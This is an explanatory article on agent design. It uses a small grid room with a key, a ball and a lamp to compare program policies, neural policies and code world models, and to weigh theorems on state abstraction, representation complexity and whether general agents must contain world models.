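# Policies written as code, learned policies and world models: what each must know, and which can take on new goals

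## What is the difference between a policy, a program policy and a world model?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game. Its builder can have it choose actions in two broad ways. The first is to give it a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes, and perhaps remembers, to an action. The second is to give it a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action, together with a planner, an algorithm that tries out actions in the model and picks those that best serve a given goal. Both policies and world models can be either source code or trained neural networks.

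### One room, two goals

A robot in a small room can illustrate the differences. The room has 5 by 5 squares and a locked door in the east wall, and it contains a key, a ball and a lamp. On each turn the robot takes one of seven actions: move one square north, south, east or west, pick up an object from its square if its hand is empty, drop what it holds, or toggle the door. Toggling opens the door if the robot is on the square in front of it and holding the key. Objects on the floor do not block the robot. The lamp flickers on and off at random, whatever the robot does. The robot sees the whole room and starts with an empty hand. Goal A is to open the door, and goal B is to put the ball in a corner.

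The room is similar to, but simpler than, the games in MiniGrid, a suite of small grid games for testing agents. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (2025) lists MiniGrid's actions, which are nearly the same as the room's, except that a MiniGrid agent has to turn to face a direction before it can move that way. A MiniGrid agent also sees only part of the grid.

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the room at one moment: where the robot, key and ball are, what the robot holds, whether the door is open and whether the lamp is on. Counting every combination gives 67,500 states, twice as many as without the lamp. The transition function T takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The reward function R defines the goal for a planner or learning algorithm by scoring what happens at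 each step.

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, use a version of this process in which the goal can vary. Their agent writes its own world model in Python. Their problem statement is a contextual Markov decision process, a tuple (C, S, A, M). C is the set of contexts, which for them are goals, S and A are the states and actions, and M turns each goal c into an ordinary decision process:

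M(c) = (S, A, T, R_c, γ)

The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γᵗrₜ, where the factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Only the reward function R has a subscript for the goal, so changing the goal changes the scoring but not the transition function T, which describes how the room works.

The lamp does not quite fit this set-up, because Tang and colleagues assume a deterministic world, in which a state and an action fix exactly one next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the more general form, in which the transition function returns a probability for each possible next state. This form can represent the lamp by giving the probabilities that it will be on or off after each action.

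### A policy for the room

Here is a policy for goal A, written as a program:

```python
def policy(s):                        # goal A: open the door
    if s.holding != "key":
        if s.robot == s.key:
            return "pickup"
        return step_toward(s.robot, s.key)
    if s.robot == DOORSTEP:
        return "toggle"
    return step_toward(s.robot, DOORSTEP)
```

The helper `step_toward` returns a move that brings the robot one square closer to a target, and `DOORSTEP` is the square in front of the door. The robot walks to the key, picks it up, walks to the door and opens it. The ball and the lamp do not appear in the program.

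This is a program policy, which is a policy written as source code, whether by a person, a search algorithm or a language model. A neural policy does the same job with the weights of a trained network. For this room, the network would take in numbers that describe the state and output a probability for each of the seven actions, and training would adjust the weights until the robot reliably reached the door. Researchers usually use "learned policy" to mean a neural one, which can mislead because an algorithm can also learn a program from experience.

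The robot in the room sees everything, so its policy can work from the current state alone. When an agent sees only part of the world, earlier observations may matter too, and the formal definitions allow for that. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a function from the history of observations and actions to the next action. Zhu's definition adds the task as an input, which makes the policy goal-conditioned. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines a goal-conditioned policy as one that takes a history and a goal, and that becomes an ordinary policy when the goal is held fixed. The program above has its goal written into its code instead of taking it as an input.

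*Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a similar program for a MiniGrid task in which the agent must unlock a door and fetch a box. The program looks up the key's position, finds a path to it by breadth-first search, adds a "pickup", finds a path to the door, adds an "unlock", and continues to the box. The path search is a small amount of planning. A policy can also contain facts about the world without having a world model. Even `step_toward` encodes which way "east" goes.

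### A world model for the same room

A world model of the room looks different:

```python
def world_model(s, action):
    n = copy(s)
    if action in MOVES:
        n.robot = move(s.robot, action)       # walls stop the robot
    elif action == "pickup" and s.holding is None:
        if s.robot == s.key:
            n.holding, n.key = "key", None
        elif s.robot == s.ball:
            n.holding, n.ball = "ball", None
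    elif action == "drop" and s.holding is not None:
        setattr(n, s.holding, s.robot)        # object lands here
        n.holding = None
    elif action == "toggle" and s.holding == "key" and s.robot == DOORSTEP:
        n.door = "open"
    n.lamp = random.choice(["on", "off"])
    return n
```

The code is longer, and it has lines for the ball and the lamp. It also contains no advice. Nothing in it favours an open door over a closed one, and the goals have to come from outside, as reward functions:

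```python
def reward_A(s): return 1 if s.door == "open" else 0
def reward_B(s): return 1 if s.ball in CORNERS else 0
```

A planner combines the two. Given the current state and `reward_B`, it uses `world_model` to predict the result of each of the seven actions, then does the same from each resulting state until it reaches a state that scores 1. The robot then takes the first action on the path to that state. Often the planner plans again after every real step so that its errors don't accumulate; Zhu describes this replanning as the usual practice in model predictive control. To switch from goal B to goal A, one passes the planner `reward_A` and leaves the world model unchanged. Planning takes more computation than running the policy, because the planner has to search each time, whereas the policy makes a few comparisons.

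A world model, a planner and a fixed goal together also turn states into actions, so strictly speaking they form a policy. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes planning as taking a world model and a goal and determining a policy. This section contrasts a rule that already contains the choice of action with a predictor that leaves the choice to be worked out later. One system can have both. The robot agent in *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) writes its world and its policy as code, and *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a world model's readable source code as material for writing a policy directly.

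"World model" is a loose term. Zhu notes that people have applied it to predictors of dynamics, to video generators and to systems that predict observations and actions together. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. The paper's core definition is narrow. It defines a world model as one that predicts the next state from a given state and action.

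A code world model is a world model in the form of an executable program, like the one above. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language agents, the language model writes the code, and the code then computes the transitions. The term can also mean a neural network that predicts how code will execute. *Code World Model* (2026) contrasts programs that serve as world models with the work of the FAIR CodeGen Team, who trained a language model on records of running Python code so that it learned to simulate execution.

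### The claim

Tang and colleagues compare policies with world models in a related-work section headed "Programs as Policies". They see an advantage in policies because a policy can leave out much of how the world works when it has no bearing on which action to take. The disadvantage is that policies "cannot readily generalize to new goals", whereas a planner can use one world model to pursue many goals.

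In the room example, the program for goal A needs no information about the ball or the lamp, but it still fetches the key if the goal changes to B.

But that example was chosen to fit the claim, and the passage is an argument rather than a finding. The paper's experiments compare WorldCoder with neural reinforcement learning and with ReAct, a method in which a language model reasons about which action to take, but not with a program policy. The wording is also softer than it first looks, since "readily" allows for policies that take on new goals with some extra work. Zhu also observes that world models need not capture every aspect of an environment either.

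*On Policy Reuse* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a different field, automated planning. It argues that planning programs are mostly limited to families of tasks with a fixed goal because they lack a rich language for describing goals and how they relate to states. For example, they can express "putting all blocks on the table" but not "building a given tower". If this explanation is right, the limitation comes from what a program can refer to and could in principle be fixed.

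Tang and colleagues also sort program policies into two waves. The first used domain-specific languages, which are small programming languages with sensors, actions and control structures chosen for one kind of task. As an example, they cite Verma and colleagues, who searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car, in a language of arithmetic, sensor readings and if-then-else branches. The program they found for the accelerator used only two of the 29 available sensors, those for the car's position across the track and its engine speed.

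The second wave uses language models and general-purpose languages such as Python. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to translate commands into short robot programs. For example, "Move rightwards until you see the apple" became a loop that keeps the robot moving until the detector finds an apple. Each program still serves one goal, so the language model handles a new goal by writing a new program. *Code to Control* (2026) learned Python policies from interaction and reward instead of commands, in Atari games and continuous control.

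### New situations, new dynamics, new goals

Much of the confusion about which approach "generalises" comes from the word itself, which covers at least three different things. The contextual decision process makes it easy to separate them. In the original version, by Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, the context can change the starting state, the transition function and the reward function. (Their example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device.) WorldCoder's version lets only the reward vary. Each of the three gives a different kind of change:

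| Change | What differs | Example in the room | Policy for goal A | World model with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New situation | Starting state | The key lies on another square | Works as it stands | Works as it stands |
| New dynamics | Transition function | A wiring fault makes "east" move the robot west | Needs a repair | Needs a similar repair |
| New goal | Reward function | Ball in a corner, not an open door | Needs a new program | Needs only a new reward function |

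The claim concerns the last row. A policy can be excellent at handling new situations but useless for a new goal. The program above is an example, since it finds the key wherever it is but wouldn't help with a different goal.

The program does not handle every new situation, though. If the robot starts with the ball in its hand, the program sends it to the key and has it try to pick the key up. The robot cannot do this with a full hand, so it repeats the failed attempt forever. The ball was irrelevant to goal A only as long as the robot started empty-handed. Whether a detail is decision-relevant, meaning that its value can change which action is best, depends on the situations that can arise as well as on the goal.

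Different research fields study different rows of the table. *Contextualize Me* (2022) explains that goal-based reinforcement learning changes the reward and typically keeps the dynamics fixed, while work on hidden-parameter processes does the reverse. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 55 test environments and found that 42 varied the state, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, with some environments varying more than one. It also found that 29 varied how the world looks to the agent, which does not arise for a robot that sees the true state of its room. None varied the reward alone. A good score for "generalisation" on these tests is therefore mostly evidence of how well a policy handles new situations. Kirk and colleagues add that where the reward does vary, the policy often needs some indication of the goal,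 because otherwise no single policy could solve all the tasks.

Some tests do isolate the goal. One step in Tang and colleagues' MiniGrid experiments keeps the dynamics the agent has already learned and changes the instruction to "open the door", which is almost word for word goal A. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of small grid worlds that isolates the goal more directly. The agent first explores a world without rewards. In the planning test, it receives a goal, a target arrangement for part of the grid, only after exploring.

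## Which details can a policy leave out, and does that make it simpler than a world model?

We can put numbers on the first half of Tang and colleagues' claim, that a policy can leave out details a world model has to include. The room's 67,500 states come from multiplying 25 squares for the robot by 675 arrangements of the key and ball, 2 states of the door and 2 of the lamp. Both objects are on the floor in 625 of the 675 arrangements, the robot holds the key in 25, and it holds the ball in the other 25. All 67,500 states can come up, because the robot can carry either object to any square. A complete world model has to predict what each of the seven actions does in every state.

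The policy for goal A needs far less information. While the door is closed and the robot is not carrying the ball, the best action depends only on the robot's square and the key's location, which is either one of 25 squares or the robot's hand. That gives 25 × 26 = 650 combinations. Each one covers 50 full states, since the ball can be on any of 25 squares and the lamp can be on or off. If the key always starts on the same square, a robot that follows the program will meet at most 50 of the 650 combinations, 25 before it picks up the key and 25 after.

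The policy can ignore the ball and the lamp for different reasons. The lamp has no effect on anything else in the room, so it is irrelevant to every goal that does not mention it. The ball is irrelevant to goal A, but a policy for goal B needs to know which squares the robot and the ball are on. That policy can ignore the key when the robot is empty-handed. A single policy that served either goal on request would have to keep track of both the key and the ball, and could ignore only the lamp.

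The ball does matter to goal A if the robot starts with it in its hand, but it changes the best action only on the key's square. Everywhere else, walking towards the key is still optimal.

### What grouped states must have in common

Researchers call this kind of simplification state abstraction. A state abstraction is a function that groups states, and an agent that uses it cannot tell the states in a group apart. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five kinds, which differ in what the states in a group must share. (MDP is short for Markov decision process.) Several of them use the optimal action value, Q*(s, a), which is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

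The finest way of grouping states preserves the model, which means that states in a group give the same immediate rewards and each action leads from them to the same groups with the same probabilities. The second finest preserves the value of each action under every policy, and the third preserves only the optimal action values. The fourth preserves only the best action and its value, and the coarsest preserves only the best action.

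*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a short paper by the same researchers (Walsh, Li and Littman), restates their main theorems. The table applies four of the five kinds to goal A, for a robot that is not carrying the ball and has not opened the door. Its last two columns give the theorems. Planning here means solving the simplified process by dynamic programming, and Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience.

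| States in a group share | What this means for goal A | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | The lamp can go, but the ball's square must stay | Gives an optimal policy | Gives an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of every action | All that matters about the ball is whether it is under the robot | Gives an optimal policy | Gives an optimal policy |
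| The best action and its value | The ball can go too | Gives an optimal policy | May not converge, but the actions it rates highest are optimal |
| The best action | Six groups are enough, one for each action the program uses | Can give a worse policy | Can give a worse policy |

A model for goal A has to include the ball, even though a good policy never touches it, because the model must also predict the results of bad actions. If the robot picks up the ball, its hand is full and it can't pick up the key, so the model must represent where the robot could pick up the ball. The optimal action values need less information, because they only have to reflect that "pickup" wastes two steps if the ball is under the robot and one step if nothing is.

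Walsh and colleagues give a similar example, a grid world with a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Preserving the action values requires X, Y and the colour, because the colour sets the penalty for one action. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y. Preserving just the best action requires only X, but planning with X alone gives a poor policy.

Even the finest abstraction depends on the goal, because it has to preserve rewards. Once the door is open, goal A gives a reward of 1 in every state from then on, so all 33,750 open-door states can share one group. A planner for goal B could not use that group.

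A small example shows the failures in the last row. Suppose a robot stands between two rooms. The left room has a chest with 10 coins, the right room has a chest with 2, and one loose coin lies on the way to the right room. The best action in either room is to open the chest, so the coarsest abstraction puts the rooms in one group. This abstraction can still represent the optimal policy, which is to go left and then open the chest. But an algorithm that learns a value for each group will give the two rooms the same value. Going right then looks better because of the loose coin, and the robot ends up with 3 coins instead of 10.

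So the coarsest abstraction always leaves enough information to write down an optimal policy, but sometimes too little to learn one from action values. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work. An algorithm that tried whole policies would find that "left, then open" earns 10 coins and "right, then open" earns 3. This helps program policies, because a search over programs can score each candidate the same way.

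Cao and Zhou (2024), in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, propose preserving the differences between the values of actions. This keeps less information than preserving the optimal action values, but more than preserving only the best action. If goal A came with a bonus whenever the lamp was on, the lamp would change the values of all seven actions by the same amount, so the differences would stay the same. As a practical case, they cite research on hospital discharge, where the order in which to send patients home depends on how much another day in hospital would change each patient's risk of readmission, not on the absolute risk.

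These differences show how much worse a wrong action is than the right one, which the coarsest abstraction leaves out. Ordinary planning over the groups can still fail even with this information, so Cao and Zhou's learning method estimates action values from the full state as it learns.

Learning on a simplified state can work even without a guarantee. *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a logic programming language to build abstract states and tested Q-learning on them in four task environments. The method reliably produced acceptable policies, and in fewer episodes than Q-learning on the full states, although it has no general guarantee of converging or of finding an optimal policy. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem of learning on grouped states. It starts from a language model's existing policy,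 searches for a more compact state, and does not retrain the policy afterwards.

Leaving out a detail that matters is harder to recover from. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs a world with four states and merges two whose best actions differ. An agent that cannot tell them apart chooses correctly half the time, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however long it learns. The total loss of a standard algorithm that sees the full state grows only with roughly the square root of time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

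### Does less detail mean a shorter program?

The figure of 650 measures how much the policy for goal A has to observe, not the length of its program. A lookup table would need 650 rows, but the program needs only a few lines because one instruction, "step towards the key", covers hundreds of those rows.

A policy can also be more complex than a world model, when it can ignore few details and no short rule covers the rest. A program that applies the rules of chess is short, but almost everything on the board can matter, and nobody has found a short rule that gives the best move. Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, has even simpler rules. Yet one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, and this may not become obvious until many moves later.

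A short program can play perfect chess if it contains the rules of the game and a planner that searches every possible continuation. Similarly, for any finite world, the shortest program for an optimal policy is no longer than the shortest exact world model plus a reward function and a general-purpose planner. But the chess program would take longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move, so the useful question is how complicated a policy has to be if it must answer quickly.

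### Theorems on representation complexity

Theorists study this question under the name representation complexity. They consider only functions that are quick to compute, such as neural networks with a fixed number of layers, and ask how large such a function must be to represent the model, the optimal policy or the optimal action values. A smaller function takes less storage. It should also take less data to learn, because there are fewer small functions to choose from and the data a learning algorithm needs typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

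*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs a world with very simple dynamics and a very jagged policy. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and there are two actions. Action 0 shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the first. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, which flips the H-th digit, ignoring carries. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), or roughly how many steps ahead still matter. The reward is about 1 if the first digit is 1, and about 0 otherwise.

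A digit in the H-th place therefore moves to the front later and produces its reward then. The agent should make sure it is a 1, so the optimal policy takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0. On a graph, the dynamics for each action have at most three straight pieces, while the optimal policy jumps between 0 and 1 and has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is 2,048 for H = 10 and over two million for H = 20.

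Accepting an approximately optimal policy does not make the policy much simpler. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A standard neural network with a fixed number of layers would therefore have to be exponentially wide to represent such a policy.

In Python, however, the model and the policy take one line each:

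```python
def world_model(s, action): return (2*s + action * 2**-H) % 1
def policy(s): return 1 if int(s * 2**(H+1)) % 2 == 0 else 0
```

Reading one binary digit is hard for a shallow network but trivial in a programming language with powers and remainders. The theorem therefore applies to neural policies and does not show that a program policy must be longer than the model.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether such gaps arise by chance. They generated 1,000 worlds with a horizon of 10 steps and random dynamics of at most four pieces per action. In 8.6% of these worlds, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they used a generator designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% of the worlds had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

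In one of these worlds, a standard deep learning algorithm did not find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million attempts. Adding a planner that looked three steps ahead in a learned model brought the agent close to the optimum. In the binary-digit world, each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces that the value function needs. But on more realistic simulated tasks, such as controlling a humanoid or turning a cube in a robot hand, sufficiently large networks did match the best known performance.

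Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, measured complexity with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. They counted a function as simple if circuits of fixed depth can compute it using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input size (the class AC⁰).

Their first example amounts to a row of n switches. Each action flips two of them, and the reward comes when all are off. AC⁰ circuits can compute the model but not the optimal values, because the agent can reach the reward only if an even number of switches are on, and AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether that number is even. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader family of worlds. Neither result depends on an unproven assumption.

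However, both results are about action values, not policies. The optimal policy for the row of switches is simple. It flips any two switches that are on.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to policies. In one of their worlds, the state contains a logical formula with n clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The agent can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one at a time and earn 1 if the formula comes out true. The model only has to update one variable at a time and check a finished assignment, which AC⁰ circuits can do. But to choose the first action correctly, the agent must know whether any assignment makes the formula true. This is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would lead to fast algorithms for a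 huge range of other search problems. Computing the optimal values is as hard as computing the optimal policy.

In the second example, the state contains a Boolean circuit, and each action computes the output of one gate. The agent earns a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. A simple rule for choosing the next gate is optimal, and both the model and the policy are in AC⁰. But finding the value of the starting state requires working out the whole circuit's output. This problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that have fast algorithms, and researchers doubt that parallel computation can speed it up much.

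Feng and Zhong also showed, under two assumptions, that no neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the optimal policy of the formula world or the optimal values of either world. The results for the formula world assume that TC⁰, a class slightly larger than AC⁰ that covers what such networks can compute, differs from NP. The result for the other world assumes that TC⁰ differs from P. Nearly all researchers believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them. Zhu and colleagues' broader family does not give a gap of this kind, because networks with a fixed number of layers can represent its optimal values. The same limits apply to transformers, the networks behind most language models. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) suggests from these limits that judging a state's value may need more step-by-step reasoning than a network can do in one pass.

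The policy in the formula world is complicated partly because it has to work for every formula. For a single formula, the optimal policy could be a list of n + 1 actions, just as the solution to one Sokoban level is a list of moves. The theorem would therefore have little bearing on a robot that faced the same starting state every day.

A complicated expert does not prove that a task is complicated, either. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a family of worlds in which exact imitation of an expert can require an arbitrarily complicated function, although the expert's action values are simple. Yet always choosing action 0 is optimal in every one of these worlds. The two hardness results for policies do not depend on the choice of expert, because Dong and colleagues' theorem covers every piecewise linear policy within 8% of the optimum, and only one first action is optimal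 in Feng and Zhong's formula world.

Both circuit papers also report experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. Zhu and colleagues trained networks of the same size to predict the next state, the reward and the optimal action values in five tasks, and the errors were by far the largest for the action values. Feng and Zhong also trained networks to predict the policy, using four tasks and several network and dataset sizes. The errors were always largest for the action values, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the next state and reward.

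This supports the theory less strongly than it seems to. Both teams measured the errors on states that a trained agent visits, and used that agent's behaviour as an approximation of the optimal policy. They also compared the error in the predicted next state with how much states vary overall. The next state usually resembles the current one, so a network that copied its input could score fairly well. Small errors in one-step predictions can also add up over a long plan, so a lower error does not by itself mean a better agent.

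### When is each one simpler?

Feng and Zhong suggest that the model is generally the simplest of the three to represent, followed by the policy and then the action values. They prove in general only that the optimal action values are at least about as complex as the optimal policy, since one can find the best action by comparing the values. They note that the model may not be the simplest in worlds with complicated transitions and no rewards, but suggest that such cases may be pathological.

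A world with no rewards at all is indeed an odd case, but it is an extreme version of something common. Dong and colleagues describe the milder version in a footnote: part of the state can be arbitrarily hard to represent while the reward depends only on the rest. If a television replaced the lamp in the room, a complete world model would have to predict what was on, and the program for goal A would stay exactly the same. The MuJoCo experiments could hardly have revealed this effect, because their states mostly describe the robot's own body. (A world model could skip the television too, and value equivalence, which requires a model to give the right value updates only for a chosen set of policies and value functions, is one way to define when this is safe.)

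A policy is clearly simpler than a world model when most of the world's complexity is irrelevant to the goal and a direct rule leads from the remaining details to the right action. Goal A meets both conditions, as do many physical tasks in which a controller only has to react, such as balancing a pole. A world model is simpler when most details matter and the world's rules are short, but a good choice depends on consequences many steps away. Chess, Sokoban and the formula world are examples. A policy that must handle every starting position in them has to be either large or slow, and a slow one is usually a planner that contains a world model.

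Whether a policy is simpler than a world model also depends on how many goals the policy must serve. Each new goal can make another detail relevant, and *General agents contain world models* proves that if a policy can pursue a wide enough range of goals, one can extract an approximate world model from it.

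## Why does a policy built for one goal not carry over to another?

Suppose the goal changes from A to B, so the robot now has to put the ball in a corner. As long as the robot isn't carrying the key, the best action depends on the robot's position (25 squares) and the ball's (25 squares or the robot's hand). That again gives 25 × 26 = 650 combinations, but the program for goal A never reads the ball's position. It fetches the key, opens the door and then toggles the open door forever. If the ball starts on a random square, the program achieves goal B only when that square is a corner, which is 4 cases out of 25.

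A program for goal B looks like this:

```python
def policy(s):                        # goal B: ball in a corner
    if s.ball in CORNERS:
        return "drop"                 # does nothing if the hand is empty
    if s.holding != "ball":
        if s.robot == s.ball:
            return "pickup"
        return step_toward(s.robot, s.ball)
    if s.robot in CORNERS:
        return "drop"
    return step_toward(s.robot, nearest_corner(s.robot))
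```

(If the key and the ball lie on the same square, "pickup" takes the key first and this program gets stuck. A complete version needs a few more lines to put the key down elsewhere.)

The program for goal A has seven lines below its `def` line, and only `return "pickup"` stays the same when the goal changes. The goal is spread across the other six lines, which determine which object the robot fetches, where the robot takes it and what the robot does there. A neural policy has the same problem, because training for goal A has shaped all of its weights and no single weight holds the goal. The weights are also harder to read than code.

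With a world model, we only need to change the reward function from `reward_A` to `reward_B` and run the planner again. The planner would also put the key aside when the two objects share a square, which the program above cannot do. This works only because the world model already had lines for the ball, although they were of little use for goal A. Without those lines, it would fail at goal B, as the old program does.

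Some of the old policy is still useful. Both programs call `step_toward`, and both fetch an object, carry it somewhere and do something there. A person, a language model or a goal compiler (a program that turns the description of a goal into a policy) could reuse these parts, but couldn't work out from the old policy which object the new goal requires.

### What a policy for many goals has to contain

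One could try to get around this by training a single goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input, on many goals at once. *General agents contain world models* shows what such a policy must contain if it works well enough. The theorem applies to finite worlds with at least two actions and fixed laws, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and its policy is deterministic. (The room would qualify if toggling could also close the door. As it is, nothing can undo opening it.)

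The simplest goals in this setting are conditions on the state and action that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n conditions is a goal of depth n, so "eventually hold the key, then eventually stand in front of the door" has depth 2. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences, in which case its depth is the length of the longest. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

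An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if its chance of success on every goal of depth up to n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Theorem 1 of the paper proves that anyone who can query the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

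√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The lamp is on with probability 0.5 after any action. For an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11, so the estimate could be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.74. At depth 101, the bound is about 0.07. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate, so an agent with δ = 0.9 gives the same bound at depth 901.

If P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero. Only the lamp is uncertain in this room, so without it the policy would reveal the room's laws exactly. For a rare event, the error can be larger than the probability itself. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, it can be as large as 0.015. An agent can therefore meet the standard while treating some rare events as impossible.

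### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof amounts to offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often the lamp is on after the robot moves north from a certain state. The robot will make five attempts, returning to the same state each time. The goal offers two options:

- move east first, and then have the lamp come on in at most k of the five attempts
- move west first, and then have the lamp come on in more than k of them

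The first move serves only to show which option the agent has chosen. The agent has to choose the more likely option to succeed as often as it can, so we raise k from 0 and note where its choice switches.

The lamp comes on at most once in five attempts with probability 19%, at most twice with probability 50%, and at most three times with probability 81%. An agent with δ = 0.1 must therefore reject "at most one", may accept or reject "at most two", and must accept "at most three". It switches from rejecting to accepting at k = 2 or k = 3, and dividing k by five gives an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6. Either estimate is off by 0.1, well within the bound of 0.24.

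Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for reaching the state and acting there and one for the result. The first move adds one more, so five attempts make a goal of depth 11 and 50 attempts make one of depth 101.

We only need to see the agent's first move, and only for a small set of goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. In principle, a planner could then use the extracted model to pursue goals that the policy itself can't handle. Extracting a model of the whole room would be slow, though, because there are about 32 billion combinations of state, action and next state, and the procedure estimates them one at a time.

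The paper tested the idea in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The extracted probabilities were still fairly accurate. With goals up to a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. But these agents chose their actions by planning with a learned model, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has. It does not show that agents trained without a model acquire one.

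The theorem is similarly limited because it proves only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

### Why a single-goal policy escapes

One bet shows only whether P is above or below a certain level, so narrowing P down takes a series of bets, which a policy with a single goal can't provide. The program for goal A would do equally well in a room where the ball vanished at the first touch, or where the lamp was always on, so we can't tell from its behaviour which of these rooms it is in.

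The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) seems to contradict this because people often read it as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. According to *General agents contain world models*, the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. That policy could take the same action in every state, so it would hardly count as a model.

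Having many goals is not enough if they all concern the next step. The paper's Theorem 2 proves that even a perfect agent of this myopic kind reveals nothing about the value of any transition probability. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. For example, suppose the goal is to have the lamp on at the next step, and every action has the same chance of achieving that. Every action is then equally good, whether the chance is 10% or 90%. The proof generalises this example by showing that whatever the agent chooses, its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in such a world the transition probabilities could have any value.

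A policy with many long-term goals can also lack most of a world model if those goals concern only part of the world. Theorem 1 requires the agent to know the lamp's odds only because some of its goals involve the lamp.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any δ below 1, the agent's failure rate will exceed δ on some sufficiently deep goal. This is because small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 1% worse than the best policy on one sub-goal does only about half as well on a goal that repeats it 69 times. We therefore can't count on making the extracted model as accurate as we like by asking about ever deeper goals.

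Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. If an agent does well on those goals, its policy must reflect a good estimate of that transition, however badly it does elsewhere. They tried this with agents that planned with incomplete models in a maze of 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at transitions that had passed the test, but it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed. The test needs the transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input, so it can confirm what an agent knows about a familiar world but can't be used to discover how an unfamiliar one works.

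### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem's other assumptions are that the policy is deterministic and that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, published in February 2026, removes both assumptions.

Random choices weaken the result. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options of a bet always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. The extension therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. For bets with N attempts, which have depth 2N + 1, the error is at most

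√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the lamp and δ = 0.1, this gives an error bound of 0.12 at depth 101, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic policy. At depth 11 the bound is 0.59, which is uninformative because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5.

The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals set no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, whether or not it notices. It only needs knowledge for the first move, when it chooses between the bets. The paper points out that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The goals also refer to the true states. An agent whose goals concerned only its observations might not need to know the hidden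 world at all.

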